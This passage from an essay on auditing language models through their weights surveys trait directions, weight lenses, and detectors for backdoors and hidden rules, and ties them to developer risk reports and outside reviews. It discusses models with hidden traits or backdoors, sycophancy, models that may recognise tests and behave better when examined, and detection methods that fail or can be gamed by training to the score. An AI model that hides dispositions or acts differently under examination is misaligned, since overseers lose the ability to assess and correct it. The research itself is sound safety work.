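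Adding the direction to a model's weights, or subtracting it, also changes the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, this changed the content of the model's answers, not just their tone. It also often worked in more varied situations than the usual method of adding a vector to the model's activations. So the direction seems to represent something about the trait itself.

An auditor can use this method only for traits that somebody has thought of and can demonstrate in examples. Its developers acknowledge that the direction may represent recognisable misalignment but miss subtler kinds. They also question how useful a single, possibly unreliable number for "evil" would be in practice. The monitoring worked better with LoRA than with fine-tuning all the weights, which is a drawback for frontier models.

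### Words in the weights

A weight lens is meant to identify a trait that nobody has thought of, by checking which words a weight change promotes. Amjith and colleagues used one to look for their students' hidden traits. For each candidate word, they computed a direction of length 1 that represents it inside the base model, relative to the other candidates. They then scored the word by

s = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖²,

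where τ is the word's direction, ΔW is the change in one matrix, and the sum runs over the matrices that write to the residual stream.

The small update from the first section, with column (2, 1, 2) and row (3, 0, 4), shows how the score works. A word with direction (⅔, ⅓, ⅔) matches the output direction exactly, so it gives a τᵀΔW of (9, 0, 12) and a score of 225. A word with direction (0, 1, 0) gives (3, 0, 4) and a score of 25. Computing these scores doesn't require running the student.

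The researchers applied the lens to 30 students whose teachers loved one of three animals or three colours. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the misses were close, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" and "turquoise" ahead of "teal". In this test, the weights were more informative than the students' answers. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much more likely each student was to give them, the trait came first for at most 17 students, compared with 25 for the lens.

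The lens always ranks some word first, so the researchers also trained ten neutral students on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt. They compared each word's score with its normal range among these students. The largest deviation perfectly separated students with a trait from neutral ones (AUROC 1.000). But ten neutral models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

Swadha and colleagues got a very different result with a similar lens. They trained LoRAs to play a household text game and gave two of them a hidden rule each. The first types "inventory" just before its winning move, and the second types "look" after it first picks something up. They followed these rules in 87% and 85% of test games, respectively. The lens ranked the rule words first, but it did the same for a LoRA with no hidden rule, and it also ranked most of the game's other commands first.

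The results probably differ because of what the models learned. The number sequences pushed the students towards no animal except the teacher's, so one word could stand out. Every game LoRA learned to type the same commands, so its weights promote those words whether or not it has a hidden rule. The rule concerns when to type a word, which a ranking of words doesn't capture. Sycophancy under pressure resembles the game rules much more than it resembles a fixation with owls, because "yes" and "you're right" are common in every assistant's replies, and a sycophantic model differs only in when it says them.

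The information was still in the weights. When Swadha and colleagues kept only the first LoRA's changes to the feed-forward layers, it still followed its rule in 92% of development games. They could also identify the rules by running the models. They recorded how each LoRA changed the model's internal activity at 200 points in the game and subtracted the average change over the three LoRAs. "Inventory" then ranked first for the LoRA with that rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. The result for "look" was similar. They chose the best layer after seeing the results, which biases these rankings in the method's favor, but the weight lens had no comparable success.

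A lens can also recover the training correctly and still mislead an auditor about the behaviour. Amjith and colleagues trained 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or the colour crimson. The hated thing was not among the lens's top ten words for any student, and the highest-ranked words were negative ones such as "coward". When the researchers added phrases to the candidates, "hate" plus the animal or colour outranked "love" plus the same word for 18 of the 19 students. Yet when asked which animal they love, students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat in 39% of answers, close to the 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and far above the original model's 8%. An auditor who trusted the lens would have expected the opposite. The lens was a better guide for crimson, which students of the crimson-hating teacher named as their favourite colour in 3% of answers, compared with 65%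 for students of a crimson-loving teacher.

### Do labelled examples resemble natural dispositions?

Natural dispositions come from rewards and examples of behaviour, and usually not from documents describing the model. AuditBench's transcript-trained models are therefore a better guide than its document-trained models to how well truncation would work in a real audit, and truncation failed on the transcript-trained models.

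Swadha and colleagues found the same weakness in a different method. Their adapter for recovering written instructions did well on LoRAs that had stored the text. When the LoRAs had been trained only on answers shaped by the instructions, it recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions, less than it got from the wrong LoRA. Attaching these LoRAs to the base model restored about half of the benefit of having the original instructions in the prompt, so they had learned the behaviour. An adapter trained on 45 LoRAs of this kind, with a smaller base model, still recovered only about 7%.

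Natural dispositions also tend to be easy to guess, which makes it harder to show that a method found them in the weights. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent compare a LoRA with its base model and write instructions from the differences. In the household game, the base model won 58% of games with these instructions and 52% with instructions the agent wrote from an unrelated LoRA, a gap small enough to be chance. A capable agent can work out good household play without studying the right LoRA. For a LoRA that followed arbitrary conventions in configuration files, the corresponding scores were 21% and 0%. Sycophancy is as easy to guess as good household play, so an auditor would need to compare a report of it with reports on much less sycophantic models.

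Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are closer to the natural case than AuditBench. In both, a model acquires a tendency that its training data don't openly show. Developers who train models on other models' outputs could pass on a trait this way without noticing. But the researchers still chose each trait or dataset, and each model had one main tendency to find. Nobody has yet tested a weight-reading method on a collection of ordinary models with carefully measured natural dispositions. This makes Premise 3 the weakest of the four.

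### What a frontier audit would require

All of these methods need the model's weights, and nearly all need a base model to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD to the weights without subtracting a base, and detected backdoors perfectly in some models but hardly better than chance in others. An auditor who subtracts the pretrained model will still miss any tendency that came from pretraining. A series of checkpoints would be more useful, because the auditor could compare neighbouring ones to find when a tendency grew.

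Frontier developers don't usually make a model with one small LoRA. Weight-reading can still work after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. WeightWatch caught at least 93% of triggered replies in fully fine-tuned models with backdoors, and over 99% in models backdoored through reinforcement learning. LoRAcles can also describe some full fine-tunes. The weight lens became somewhat less accurate as the LoRA's rank grew. It put the trait first among 30 options for ten of 12 students at rank 64 and eight at rank 256. None of these tests involved the months of post-training that a frontier model may go through.

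In a commercial model, many learned behaviours share the same matrices. Truncation to one direction found nothing in a model with only 52 learned behaviours. WeightWatch works better because it examines over a thousand directions, but somebody then has to decide which of the summaries are worrying.

To be 95% confident that a method wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models, an auditor has to test it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. For sycophancy, it is also unclear what "clean" would mean, because every model is sycophantic to some degree. A more practical test might be to take many checkpoints of one model, measure how often each gives in to pressure, and check whether the weight-based score ranks them in the same order. This would show whether the score tracks the behaviour in that model, but it would not establish an error rate for other models.

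The largest models in the tests on natural or commercial training have about 8 billion weights, so there is almost no direct evidence for or against Premise 4. The calculations could be run on a much larger model, but it is uncertain how accurate the results would be.

### The evidence behind current audits

Developers already have to judge whether their models have dangerous dispositions, and they do it mostly by means other than analysing weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It makes separate arguments about pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in general, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. Its claim that severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed rests on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training,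 an analysis of how the company trained these models, and an alignment assessment. It also relies on monitoring to limit the harm from whatever the assessment misses.

Weight-reading doesn't appear in any of this argument's headings, although the alignment assessment could include it. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. Weight-reading would be most valuable for these problems. A weight lens never runs the model, so the model can't behave better because it is being examined.

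METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the report's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. As models become more capable, judging the risk to be low will depend more on evidence about their dispositions.

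Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Weight-reading could provide a partly independent check. But if developers trained models until the weight-based scores looked good, those scores could become just as uninformative.

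### Inside and outside the laboratory

A developer has the weights, saved checkpoints and training data that these methods need, and it can build trait directions by fine-tuning pairs of copies of its model toward opposite traits. It could run a lens after each stage of training and use any surprising result to decide what to test next. A high error rate would be acceptable for this use, because a false lead would only waste some testing and the developer has other evidence to rely on.

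Outsiders can do some of this for open models, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, if the developer also releases the base model. For closed models, they depend on what the developer shares. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it made no redactions. METR later received much more, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That work concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research, not dispositions, but it shows that developers may redact commercially sensitive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers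 move faster.

The results of weight-reading would be sensitive for the same reason. WeightWatch revealed that three developers had apparently trained their models on prompts for an image generator, which is the kind of detail a company may want to keep from competitors. As a compromise, the outside auditor could write the code, the developer could run it on its own computers, and the auditor could see the full results but publish only the conclusions. The auditor would also need to confirm that the developer had run the code on the deployed model. A hash of the weights could do that, if the auditor can check it against the model that customers use.
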